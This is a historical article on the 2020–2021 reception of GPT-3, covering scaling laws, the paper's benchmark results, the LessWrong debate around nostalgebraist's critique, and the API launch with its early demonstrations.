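# How machine learning researchers and companies received GPT-3, 2020 to 2021

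## What GPT-3 was, and what researchers expected of larger models in early 2020

GPT-3 (Generative Pre-trained Transformer 3) is a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, which also enables it to write. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, described it in a paper on 28 May 2020 and opened it to selected users through an online service on 11 June. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, about ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it. Its design was almost the same as that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, so the reception of GPT-3 was partly an argument about size. Researchers disagreed over how much a neural network would improve from greater size and more training text alone, and GPT-3 was a large and expensive test of that approach.

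### Predicting text and performing tasks

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, based on the text so far. Lapata's 2025 lecture at the University of Edinburgh, *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, uses the example "ICML 2021 is hosted". A model might give "online" a probability of 0.20, "virtually" 0.12 and "by" 0.08. To write, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. It can also score a finished text by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. This lets it answer a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers.

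The model gets these probabilities from pre-training. The training program runs through a very large amount of text, compares the prediction at each position with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The error is called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss. Stanford CS324, a 2022 university course on large language models, explains perplexity as an average branching factor. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

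Pre-training does not fit a model to any particular task. In early 2020, researchers usually followed it with fine-tuning, a second round of training on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and produces a copy specialised for that task. It gave the best scores on most benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing models. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) raised three objections to fine-tuning. Every new task needs its own dataset. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental regularities in it, so that its benchmark score overstates its grasp of the task. And people do not need thousands of examples to understand what they are being asked to do.

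Their alternative was to put the task into the prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue. The paper's illustration is a translation into French:

| Setting | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Translate English to French: cheese => |
| One-shot | Translate English to French: sea otter => loutre de mer, cheese => |
| Few-shot | Translate English to French: sea otter => loutre de mer, peppermint => menthe poivrée, plush giraffe => girafe peluche, cheese => |

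In each case the right continuation is "fromage". Fine-tuning would change the model's parameters after each of these word pairs, but here the parameters stay fixed, and the pairs affect the answer only because they come before it in the prompt. Researchers call putting examples in the prompt few-shot learning or in-context learning. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, including both prompt and answer, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples.

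GPT-2 had already worked this way in 2019, but it performed badly. It got 4% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage in conversation, and by 2020 the best fine-tuned system scored more than 35 points higher. A reader in early 2020 could reasonably have seen prompting as a curiosity.

### Model sizes and the scaling law

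GPT-3 followed two years of rapid growth in the size of language models. The earlier models that Brown and colleagues list are all transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. OpenAI's first GPT had about 100 million parameters in 2018, and Google's BERT had 300 million later that year. In 2019 came GPT-2 with 1.5 billion, Nvidia's Megatron-LM with 8 billion and Google's T5 with 11 billion. Microsoft's Turing-NLG reached 17 billion in February 2020. These are dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. GPT-3's tenfold lead in size is over dense models only, since a few mixture-of-experts models already had up to 100 billion parameters, though they used only a small part of them at any one time.

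Language models grew much faster than chips improved. Narayanan, Gale and colleagues, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), estimated that the largest models grew roughly tenfold a year, while hardware capacity took about four years to grow tenfold. Developers made up the difference by joining more processors together, which cost more money.

In January 2020 a group mostly at OpenAI published a measurement of what the extra size bought. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. In words: each time the number of parameters is multiplied by a fixed factor, the loss shrinks by a fixed percentage, provided that data and training time do not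 run short. As a formula,

L(N) = (Nc / N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters (leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions) and Nc a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The gain is small and the price of larger gains is steep: on this formula, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. What made the result striking was its regularity. Similar laws held for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and for the computation used in training (exponent 0.050), some of them over more than six orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered.

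The group also concluded from the fits that a developer with ten times more computation should make the model about five times larger and give it only about twice as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Hoffmann and others revised this division of computation in 2022, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes. That paper credits Kaplan and colleagues with the first systematic observation of the law in language modelling, and says it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law.

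In their January paper, Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend had to level off eventually, because human text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. From an inconsistency between their own formulas, they guessed that this would happen at or before about a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, give or take a factor of ten. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second.) They thought that point was still many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, four months later, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. They also cautioned that their law described loss, and that nobody had shown that a steadily lower loss would bring steadily better performance on tasks people care about.

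### What researchers expected next

There is little direct evidence of what researchers expected of larger models in early 2020, only some published remarks and the recollections of people who already knew how things had turned out.

The clearest published objection to scaling came in April 2020 from *Experience Grounds Language*, a paper by Yonatan Bisk and others that Brown and colleagues quote and dispute. It looked at LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. Between Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, the number of parameters had doubled and the score had risen by 1.5%. Bisk and the others concluded that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Their figure does not settle much by itself, because the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues also predicts only a small improvement from one doubling. The disagreement was over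 whether many small improvements would add up to a significant one.

Sam Bowman, then a professor at New York University, helped run a benchmark leaderboard and checked other groups' submissions. In an oral history that Quanta Magazine published in 2025, Bowman recalled a background assumption that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. But more and more of the submissions were old or simple ideas on a larger scale, which suggested otherwise. In the same history, Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, recalled accepting that larger models would beat any benchmark researchers gave them, but not finding this interesting.

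Doubts about the strategy also continued after the GPT-3 paper. *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay from September 2020, questioned whether the field could keep pairing deep networks with ever more data and computation. It said the next breakthrough might need a different combination of hardware, software and algorithm.

Few people expected the gains to continue, and those named in the record worked at or with OpenAI. The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant language model would show continued gains. It calls Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, an early advocate of scaling up such models, and says that Dario Amodei designed and led the research. These credits are weak evidence of foresight because they were written after the model had succeeded. The January paper is better evidence because it predates GPT-3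 and states an expectation that larger language models would perform better than current ones.

Even Brown and colleagues, who trained GPT-3, wrote in their paper's section on limitations that scaling up pure text prediction would probably run into limits and might already be doing so. They noted that the training objective treats every token as equally important, and that a model trained only on text has no contact with images or physical things. They expected that researchers would have to supplement text prediction with other methods, such as learning a model's goals from human feedback.

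### How OpenAI built and tested GPT-3

To measure the effect of size, OpenAI trained eight models of the same general design, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, which was little text for a model the size of GPT-3 by the standards of the time. Facebook's RoBERTa-Large, about one five-hundredth the size, had trained on 2,000 billion. OpenAI was following the January rule of favouring model size over data.

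Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of it down to 570 gigabytes, keeping pages that resembled a set of better sources, and removed near-duplicates. This material made up 60% of the text processed during training. Another 22% came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from English Wikipedia (the shares are rounded). About 93% of the words were English. Training the largest model took nearly ten times as much computation as training T5, and Lapata gives an estimated cost of roughly 10 million dollars.

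A dataset this broad may contain the answers to the benchmark tests. OpenAI tried to delete passages that overlapped with the benchmarks, but a bug left some of them in, and the company judged a second training run too expensive. Brown and colleagues rescored the model on only the questions with no detectable overlap with the training data, and most scores changed little. They marked the results on two tests as doubtful. The score fell by 3 points on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, and by 2.6% on the Winograd schemas, which test whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. They also dropped several language-modelling tests that the training data contained almost entirely.

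The team then ran all eight models, without fine-tuning, on more than two dozen existing datasets and a set of new tasks. They tried each dataset and task with no examples, with one, and with as many as were useful. The loss was close to what they had expected from the January paper. It followed the power law for another two orders of magnitude of computation, with at most a slight bend at the end.

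### The scores

All the scores below date from May 2020. Later models have far surpassed these scores, which are included only to show the evidence readers had that year. The last column gives the best result Brown and colleagues knew of from an earlier system, usually a fine-tuned one.

| Test | Task | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
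| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA | Answer questions about a passage in conversation | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions | Answer search-engine questions | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE-h | High school English examinations | 45.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 34.5 | 40.2 | 48.3 |

The CoQA figures are F1 scores, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

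The TriviaQA result was impressive because GPT-3 answered from its parameters alone, after 64 examples in the prompt. The earlier system, which scored 68.0%, had trained on trivia questions and could look things up in a store of 21 million documents. GPT-3 also gained 18 points on LAMBADA, the benchmark that Bisk and the others had used to argue that scaling was bringing diminishing returns. Part of that gain came from including a few fill-in-the-blank examples in the prompt, which showed that the missing word must end the sentence. A plain language model otherwise has no indication of this.

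GPT-3 also had clear weaknesses. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks that the field treated as a summary of progress, it averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. That beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large (69.0) but fell short of the best fine-tuned system (89.0). In WiC, one of the eight tasks, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing (50%), while the best system scored 76.1%. There was a similar weakness on ANLI, where none of the seven smaller models did noticeably better than guessing (about 33%). Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 struggled with tasks that require comparing two pieces of text. They suspected this was because it reads only from left to right and cannot go back over a sentence, as BERT in effect can.

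Arithmetic was one of the new tasks, and no one had trained the model for it. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions right. With three digits, it got 80.2% and 94.2%. Accuracy fell to 25 to 26% with four digits and 9 to 10% with five, and was 29.2% on two-digit multiplication. A search of the training data for the three-digit problems, to check whether the model had memorised them, found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than in recall. The 13-billion-parameter model solved only about half of the two-digit addition and subtraction problems and under 10% of everything else. A reader could take these results either as a sudden new ability or as proof that the model had never grasped addition, since a person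 who can add three-digit numbers can also add five-digit ones.

The easiest result to understand was that people could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. OpenAI took the headlines and subtitles of 25 real articles, had the models write articles of about 200 words to match, and asked around 80 Americans per model to say which articles a machine had written. They were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model, 76% about the smallest of the eight models, and 52% about GPT-3, when guessing would have given 50%. A smaller trial with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%. The test measured whether the prose was plausible. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines, and Brown and colleagues noted that factual errors could reveal that a machine had written its articles. In longer texts it still repeated itself, contradicted itself and became incoherent.

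Stanford's CS324 course later described GPT-3's benchmark results as mixed, far ahead on pure language modelling but far behind systems trained on large amounts of labelled data. Readers' impressions in 2020 therefore depended on what they compared it with. GPT-3 usually did worse than the best specialised systems, but it was an enormous improvement on GPT-2, an attempt at the same thing a year earlier.

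### Few-shot scores and model size

Brown and colleagues argued that few-shot scores rise faster than zero-shot scores as models grow, so larger models not only score higher but also get more out of the examples in their prompts. The paper's title refers to this claim. Their main evidence was an average over 42 benchmarks, which they warned readers not to treat as rigorous. The SuperGLUE averages show the same pattern. They come from the development set, whose answers are public, so they differ slightly from the official test score of 71.8.

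| Parameters | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 50.2 | 9.6 |
| 350 million | 47.4 | 56.2 | 8.8 |
| 760 million | 46.8 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 60.0 | 10.4 |
| 2.7 billion | 50.1 | 64.3 | 14.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 52.3 | 63.6 | 11.3 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 66.9 | 12.5 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 73.2 | 15.0 |

The zero-shot average rises 17.6 points from the smallest model to the largest, and the few-shot average rises 23.0. The gap between them widens, though unevenly, and is partly an artefact of format. On WiC, a yes-or-no task, models of multiple sizes score zero without examples, although random guessing would get half the answers right. The models were probably not answering in the form that the scoring required, and examples correct that without teaching anything about word meanings.

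The benefit of adding examples to the prompt grew with model size on some benchmarks but not on others. On LAMBADA, fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the smallest model's score by about 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10, which fits well with the claim that larger models are better at learning from context. On TriviaQA, few-shot prompting beat zero-shot by 15.7 points for the 13-billion-parameter model but by only 6.9 for GPT-3, because the largest model had become much better at answering without examples. Brown and colleagues said only that the widening gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores "perhaps" meant that larger models were better at learning from context.

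The paper left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples in its prompt or only using them to recognise tasks it had already met in pre-training. Learning new tasks this way would mean that size had produced an ability nobody had trained for, and that still larger models might learn almost anything from a short prompt. If the examples only help the model recognise a task, the result is more modest, and a better-worded prompt with no examples should work nearly as well.

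Later evidence suggests that GPT-3 recognised translation as a task it already knew, rather than learning it from the examples in the prompt. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, a 2023 study, scrambled the example pairs and found that the text in the target language mattered most, while the source text contributed almost nothing. A zero-shot prompt designed to convey the same information without any pairs was competitive with few-shot prompting. Results on some of the invented tasks suggest instead that the model did learn from the examples. One task was to recover a word with a random symbol or space inserted between each of its letters, which is unlikely to be common on the web. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples and 67% with a hundred, while the smallest model, also given a hundred, solved about 0.1%. Brown and colleagues thought that whether a model learns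 a task or recognises it might well differ from task to task.

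## The first reaction to the paper, May and June 2020

OpenAI put the GPT-3 paper, by Brown and colleagues, online on 28 May 2020 and did little to promote it. The company's web page for the paper has only the abstract and author list. Outsiders could not try the model until OpenAI opened its online service, the API (application programming interface), two weeks later. Until then, readers had to judge GPT-3 from about 70 pages of scores, graphs and samples.

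Gwern Branwen, an essayist and early advocate of scaling, remembered researchers' response as cold. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen wrote that the paper met "remarkably little interest from researchers" and little public discussion that was not dismissive. In a 2022 sequel, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen went further and described the consensus as disappointment. Branwen was not a neutral witness, since a hostile reception makes the people who turned out to be right look better. Press reports and forum threads from those weeks support only part of this account.

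### Press and forum attention

The technology press covered the paper within a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts gigantic GPT-3 language model with 175 billion parameters* reported strong and weak results, including GPT-3's trouble comparing two sentences, and described OpenAI's tests for racial and gender bias. Its reporter asked whether OpenAI would release the full model or one of the smaller ones, but a spokesperson declined to comment. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new text generator writes sad poems and corrects lousy grammar* (2020) was more playful. Its writer admitted to not having finished the paper, preferred the fake news article that human judges had found easiest to spot, and joked that journalists' jobs were safe because the model cost too much to run. The writer also described GPT-3 as ten times larger than GPT-2, when it was more than a hundred times larger.

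OpenAI wrote no blog post and ran no publicity campaign, as Branwen said, and The Next Web wrote that the company had "quietly unveiled" the model. Reporters covered it anyway, and neither report was dismissive.

Forum users paid attention too. Some weeks after the API opened, Lambda, a company that sells AI hardware, compiled a roundup called *GPT-3 A Hitchhiker's Guide*. It lists the points and comments that threads had collected by then on forums such as Hacker News, which is used mostly by programmers.

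| Subject of the thread | Forum | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPT-3 paper, 29 May | Hacker News | 431 | 291 |
| The GPT-3 paper, 29 May | Reddit | 271 | 113 |
| Lambda's technical overview, 3 June | Reddit | 408 | 207 |
| "Why GPT-3 Matters" | Hacker News | 198 | 142 |
| "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper?" | Hacker News | 142 | 80 |
| Branwen's essay on GPT-3, 18 July | Hacker News | 291 | 200 |

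The paper drew more points and comments on Hacker News than Branwen's essay did in July, when people were already sharing examples of GPT-3's writing, though points measure attention rather than approval. Some of that attention went to the cost of training. In the technical overview *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Chuan Li, Lambda's chief science officer, estimated that training would cost at least $4.6 million at cloud prices and would take 665 years on a single high-end graphics card. mippie_moe started a Reddit thread about the overview titled "GPT-3, The $4,600,000 Language Model". Li also thought it was unclear whether the model had learned to reason or only to memorise its training data more cleverly.

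Some early reviews were favourable. *Why GPT-3 Matters* acknowledged that GPT-3 did significantly worse than fine-tuned systems on most tasks, but stressed that scores kept improving as model size increased across four orders of magnitude. The newsletter Dynamically Typed found what the model's size made possible interesting. However, *GPT-3 paper review*, a post on a forum for deep learning practitioners, described the paper as disappointing because it was long and still did not explain how OpenAI had spread the model over many processors.

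Branwen's phrase for the supposed consensus is the title of an essay, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, which nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous writer who worked in NLP (natural language processing), wrote at the end of May. The essay's history is evidence against a consensus. Nostalgebraist said in the comments that he had taken a critical tone to head off the hype he expected. When he posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, it drew many downvotes, and at one point the most upvoted comment was from someone who disagreed with it.

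But LessWrong is a poor sample of language researchers, and few comments by named researchers clearly date from before July. Most of those in Lambda's roundup respond to the later excitement over the API. Branwen may therefore have been right about many people in the field. Even nostalgebraist, who did not side with him, later gave this view some support. In 2021 he complained that people who were not alarmed by larger language models often did not seem to be paying attention, and shrugged at a sudden leap in ability. His complaint suggests indifference more than a consensus of disappointment.

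### The case for disappointment

The critic liked language models. He had fine-tuned GPT-2 on many collections of text and ran a Tumblr bot built on it. He complained that the GPT-3 paper added little to what GPT-2 had already shown.

He started with the design. GPT-3 is a bigger GPT-2, and several groups had been making transformers bigger since 2019. In his view, GPT-2 had arguably been a fundamental advance because it revealed the power of much larger transformers when people did not know about it. By 2020, he thought, everyone knew. This was the weakest step in his argument, because Bisk and others had argued against further expansion only a month earlier, so at least some researchers were not convinced.

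He also objected to the benchmarks. GPT-2 had done passably on tasks nobody had prepared it for, and nostalgebraist compared it to a child prodigy, whose performance is impressive given how little preparation it took. The GPT-3 paper seemed to him to focus on the scores themselves, which were not especially good, least of all on SuperGLUE.

He then turned to few-shot learning, the paper's main subject. If GPT-3 really learned from the examples in its prompt, its score should keep rising as the number of examples increased. The paper has many graphs of score against model size, but on a first reading he found only one of score against the number of examples, for SuperGLUE. One example was better than none, but further examples barely changed the score. He later found a second graph, near the start of the paper, and admitted that it was more impressive. It shows GPT-3 gaining a great deal from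 extra examples on the task of removing random symbols from a word, so the SuperGLUE result does not hold for every task.

The arithmetic tests bothered him for a different reason. OpenAI had put 50 solved problems in the prompt, and he asked what the fiftieth could add to the first 49, except to rule out some perverse system that looks like addition 98% of the time. He reasoned that if GPT-3 had already learned ordinary addition from its training text, including what a plus sign means, the examples should hardly matter. They would matter a great deal if it had a general ability to work out the rules of any formal system from examples, but that would be a kind of general intelligence, and he thought OpenAI would have said so if it believed that.

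He also thought OpenAI had neglected its best result, which was that GPT-3 could use a made-up word after being given its definition. Given the invented verb "to farduddle", defined as jumping up and down very fast, GPT-3 wrote a natural sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". Linguists give children tests like this, and earlier language models had struggled with them. OpenAI reported six successes in six tries but did not repeat the test on a larger sample or compare models of different sizes.

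### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a LessWrong member who wrote about AI forecasting, gave the most popular reply. He read the GPT-2 paper as a prediction that the same design would become more capable and more general when scaled up, and said OpenAI had now confirmed it. In his view, it hardly mattered that GPT-3 contained no new idea, because the prediction could have failed and testing it cost millions of dollars.

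nostalgebraist agreed that the results confirmed a familiar prediction that nobody had tested at this size. Another commenter, dxu, pressed him on what he would have forecast for a model with 175 billion parameters. He answered that he would have expected better text prediction, similar gains on tasks, and a large remaining advantage for fine-tuning. All of that happened. But dxu objected that "existing trends will continue" is a trivial forecast unless it comes with some idea of where they stop, and that it is easy to find a result unsurprising afterwards.

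nostalgebraist's main reply was that a smooth fall in the loss does not mean smooth gains on tasks. He pointed to an appendix of the paper that graphs each task separately. He thought the curves for many tasks, including WiC, ANLI and most of the reading comprehension tests, had mostly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, still short of fine-tuned systems. The curves for others, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were too noisy to read. He found the trend more encouraging in translation, in filling in missing words and in the invented tasks. In his view, the paper's steadily rising average over all benchmarks hid these differences.

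The same graphs led dxu to the opposite conclusion. On BoolQ, ANLI's third round, arithmetic and several other tasks, performance barely improved across the smaller models and then jumped at a larger one. Dxu therefore thought a flat curve might only mean that the model was not yet big enough. After checking the graphs again, nostalgebraist replied that most of these jumps could not be told apart from noise.

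Neither reading had firm support. The average on SuperGLUE dips slightly between the models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so small movements on a single task mean little. On ANLI's third round, only one model's score supports a jump. Arithmetic is dxu's best example, because accuracy on two-digit addition went from about half to 100% from one model size to the next, and nostalgebraist accepted that some basic abilities appeared only at very large scale. WiC, where GPT-3 had scored no better than guessing, turned out to be poor evidence for nostalgebraist's view. A later comment in the thread reports that Matt Brockman closed half the gap to the best systems by rewording the prompt, so the flat curve was the result of a bad prompt.

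He proposed settling the question about arithmetic by making up an operation, giving the model examples of it, and seeing whether it did nearly as well as on real addition. The result would suggest whether the model was reasoning generally or relying on familiarity with ordinary sums. Nobody in the thread reported running the experiment.

Some commenters did say how much the paper had changed their views. One went from 60% to 90% on whether language models could be scaled up, and from about 20% to 30% on whether some form of transformative AI was less than five years away. Another went from under 30% to over 60% on whether scaling current techniques would lead to superintelligence, citing the sudden improvements on dxu's list and GPT-3's arithmetic, which this person had tried and failed to get from GPT-2. These were a few self-selected people on one forum, but the paper's graphs and tables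 changed their minds without a demonstration.

### What the critic later changed

In July 2021 nostalgebraist drafted a longer account of his views, *larger language models may disappoint you*, and published it unfinished on 26 November. By then he placed himself between people who were too impressed by scaling and those who were not impressed enough. He accepted that the loss would keep falling as developers added data and computation, and that it might fall until only the true randomness of text remained. He also accepted that a program which predicted text that well would have a large share of human abilities. But he questioned how quickly this would happen. Ten times more computation might make a model noticeably smarter, or the important abilities might lie in the last tiny fraction of the loss, far out of reach.

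He thought prompting could not establish that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, which was the usual evidence for rapid progress. A prompt tests both whether the model can do a task and whether it can identify which task the user means. Larger models improve at both, so some of the apparent gain in ability comes from identifying the task better. Fine-tuning removes the need to identify the task from a prompt, and a fine-tuned BERT-Large, 500 times smaller, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the paper's tasks. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its few-shot scores showed, or the extra size had improved it very little.

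Janus, another pseudonymous writer, replied with an example of how much the prompt matters. GPT-3 sorted a list of five integers correctly 28% of the time when janus described the task in English, 50% with ten worked examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt written like Python documentation. The best prompt contained no extra information about how to sort. This supports the complaint that few-shot scores are a poor measure of what a model can do, and weakens nostalgebraist's 2020 argument from flat curves, which relied on those scores.

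The same reply offered a way for smooth and sudden improvement to go together. Suppose a task takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. If one mistake ruins the answer and the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is pⁿ. For 100 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Steady improvement in each prediction can therefore look like no progress for a long time and then like a breakthrough. In the comments, nostalgebraist said he had not thought of this before and that it might explain the jump in arithmetic. He noted that it did not apply everywhere, since writing ordinary prose also takes many steps but its quality improves smoothly.

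He had already corrected a related claim in the draft, where he wrote that scaling almost never "flips a switch" and that arithmetic was the only exception he knew. Before publishing, he added that he had written this without knowing about BIG-Bench, a large collaborative set of test tasks. Its organisers had shown preliminary results in May 2021, with two examples of smooth improvement and two of sudden improvement at around 100 billion parameters.

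His view on the larger question changed little. He expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal", with no kind of intelligence that GPT-2 lacked, and he expected little from their abstract reasoning. Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing computer code, did not change his mind much. He turned out to be wrong about the reasoning of later models, although their developers had by then added other kinds of training to text prediction, so the improvement was not due to size alone.

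In December 2021 he reviewed the original essay and judged that it had held up well. He still thought that OpenAI's talk of "meta-learning", or learning how to learn, had confused people. The later experiments support him on translation, but not on the invented word puzzles. He also still thought that most of the paper's effort had gone into reproducing what BERT could do. He withdrew his complaint about the name GPT-3 and his description of the paper as about the least interesting one on transformers imaginable in 2020. He now wrote that it was valuable to know what happens across such a large increase in size, and that he had been wrong to treat the answer as settled.

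He also admitted that he had misjudged how people would use the model. In 2020 he had written that spending a few days preparing training data usually gave him better results than anything he could get without it, and that people would always prefer fine-tuning to prompts. He had thought the few-shot results were a laboratory demonstration and assumed that OpenAI did not intend them as a practical method. He wrote that the release of the API "blindsided" him.

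## The API and the public demonstrations, June to September 2020

OpenAI opened the API, its first commercial product, on 11 June 2020. In the launch post, OpenAI (2020) described it as a "text in, text out" interface for virtually any task in English. Many people formed their opinion of GPT-3 that summer from what the first users chose to post on Twitter and blogs.

### What users could do

A user typed a prompt into a web page or sent it from a program, along with a few settings, such as a cap on the length of the answer. Max Woolf, who had built tools for generating text with GPT-2, gave the example of sending "This is a test" with a cap of five tokens. GPT-3 returned "of reading speed. You". The prompt contained no request, so the model continued the sentence.

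Another setting, the temperature, controlled how random the output was. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable next token. At a higher temperature T, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results so they add up to 1, and draws a token at random using these new probabilities. In the earlier example of "ICML 2021 is hosted", "online" had a probability of 0.20 and "virtually" 0.12. At T = 1, "online" is 1.7 times as likely as "virtually". At T = 0.5, it is 2.8 times as likely, the square of the first ratio. Woolf advised a temperature of 0 for practical tasks such as web page mock-ups and a high one for playful writing. Above 0, the same prompt usually gave a different text each time, so a user who disliked one answer could ask for another.

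According to a summary that the developer Shreya Shankar posted on 18 July, which the website AIhub reproduced in a collection of tweets about GPT-3, users had four models of different sizes and basically one function, and they could not fine-tune the models. OpenAI's launch post had mentioned training on a user's own examples, but people with ordinary access did not yet have that option.

This simplicity was part of the appeal. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that users needed "no machine learning expertise", as Vanian reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (2020). Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the same reporter that merely beating academic benchmarks "was never what we cared about". That position suited OpenAI, because its model trailed fine-tuned systems on many benchmarks and most of the people it hoped to reach would never read benchmark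 results.

### Who got access

At launch the API was in private beta, open only to people OpenAI approved. Others could join a waiting list. VentureBeat reported that the API would be free for two months. Several companies had already tried it, including Reddit, the search company Algolia, the study-aid company Quizlet and the legal technology company Casetext, as had researchers at the Middlebury Institute.

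A few individuals, including Gwern Branwen and the humorist Janelle Shane, got access to the API in June. OpenAI invited more people over the next few weeks, according to Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, which explains why so many examples appeared in July. OpenAI's separate programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants by 18 September but had admitted only a very limited number of researchers. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, had repeatedly asked for access without getting it, according to Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World*. The people most likely to post enthusiastic examples therefore often had access before the people most likely to test the model systematically.

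OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The revenue would help pay for research, few organisations could afford to run a model that large, and the company could cut off users who misused it. OpenAI banned harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and it reviewed applications before they could go live. The developer Mckay Wrigley built Learn From Anyone, a site for simulated conversations with historical figures, in three hours. Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* reported on 20 July that the site had spread quickly and then gone offline during an OpenAI security review.

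### One prompt, step by step

Shankar (2020), in *gpt3 sandbox*, a toolkit for building demonstrations, showed how a few examples could turn GPT-3 into a code writer. The task was to turn a spoken description of a formula into LaTeX, the code that mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The toolkit puts the label "input:" before each description and "output:" before each piece of code, with a blank line between pairs. With two examples, the prompt contains this text:

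| Description, after "input:" | Code, after "output:" |
|---|---|
| Two plus two equals four | `2 + 2 = 4` |
| The integral from zero to infinity | `\int_0^{\infty}` |
| integral from a to b of f of x | (left for GPT-3 to write) |

Shankar first tried the last description with no examples, and GPT-3 repeated it back with "b" misspelled as "be". When the prompt included the first example pair, GPT-3 wrote only the label "output:". With both pairs, it correctly wrote `\int_a^b f(x) dx`.

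A description alone could be followed by almost any kind of text. After two descriptions with their code and then a third description, the most probable continuation is code for the third. The examples contain no f(x), no limits called a and b, and no closing dx, so GPT-3 must have learned those conventions in pre-training. The pairs mainly showed it which kind of text the user wanted. Without a stopping point, GPT-3 would continue with a fourth description, so the toolkit made the API stop whenever the model began another "input:". Shankar's instructions show only one answer for each prompt, and the default temperature was 0.5, so another run could have given a different answer.

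### Web pages and spreadsheets

Sharif Shameem, a web developer, used the same method for the demonstration that made GPT-3 famous. On 13 July he posted a video of a program that took a description of a web page, had GPT-3 write the code, and displayed the result. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) quoted one of his descriptions, "a button that looks like a watermelon". In another, according to Business Insider, he asked for the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons, and got a copy of Google's home page. On 17 July he posted a working app written in React, a library for building interactive web pages.

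Shameem said he had written only two samples to show GPT-3 what he wanted. He mentioned a few failures, such as code for tables that ran past a 512-token limit, but he did not say how many descriptions he had tried or how many attempts each took. Branwen, who went through the React examples, wrote that the code often worked or needed fairly small fixes.

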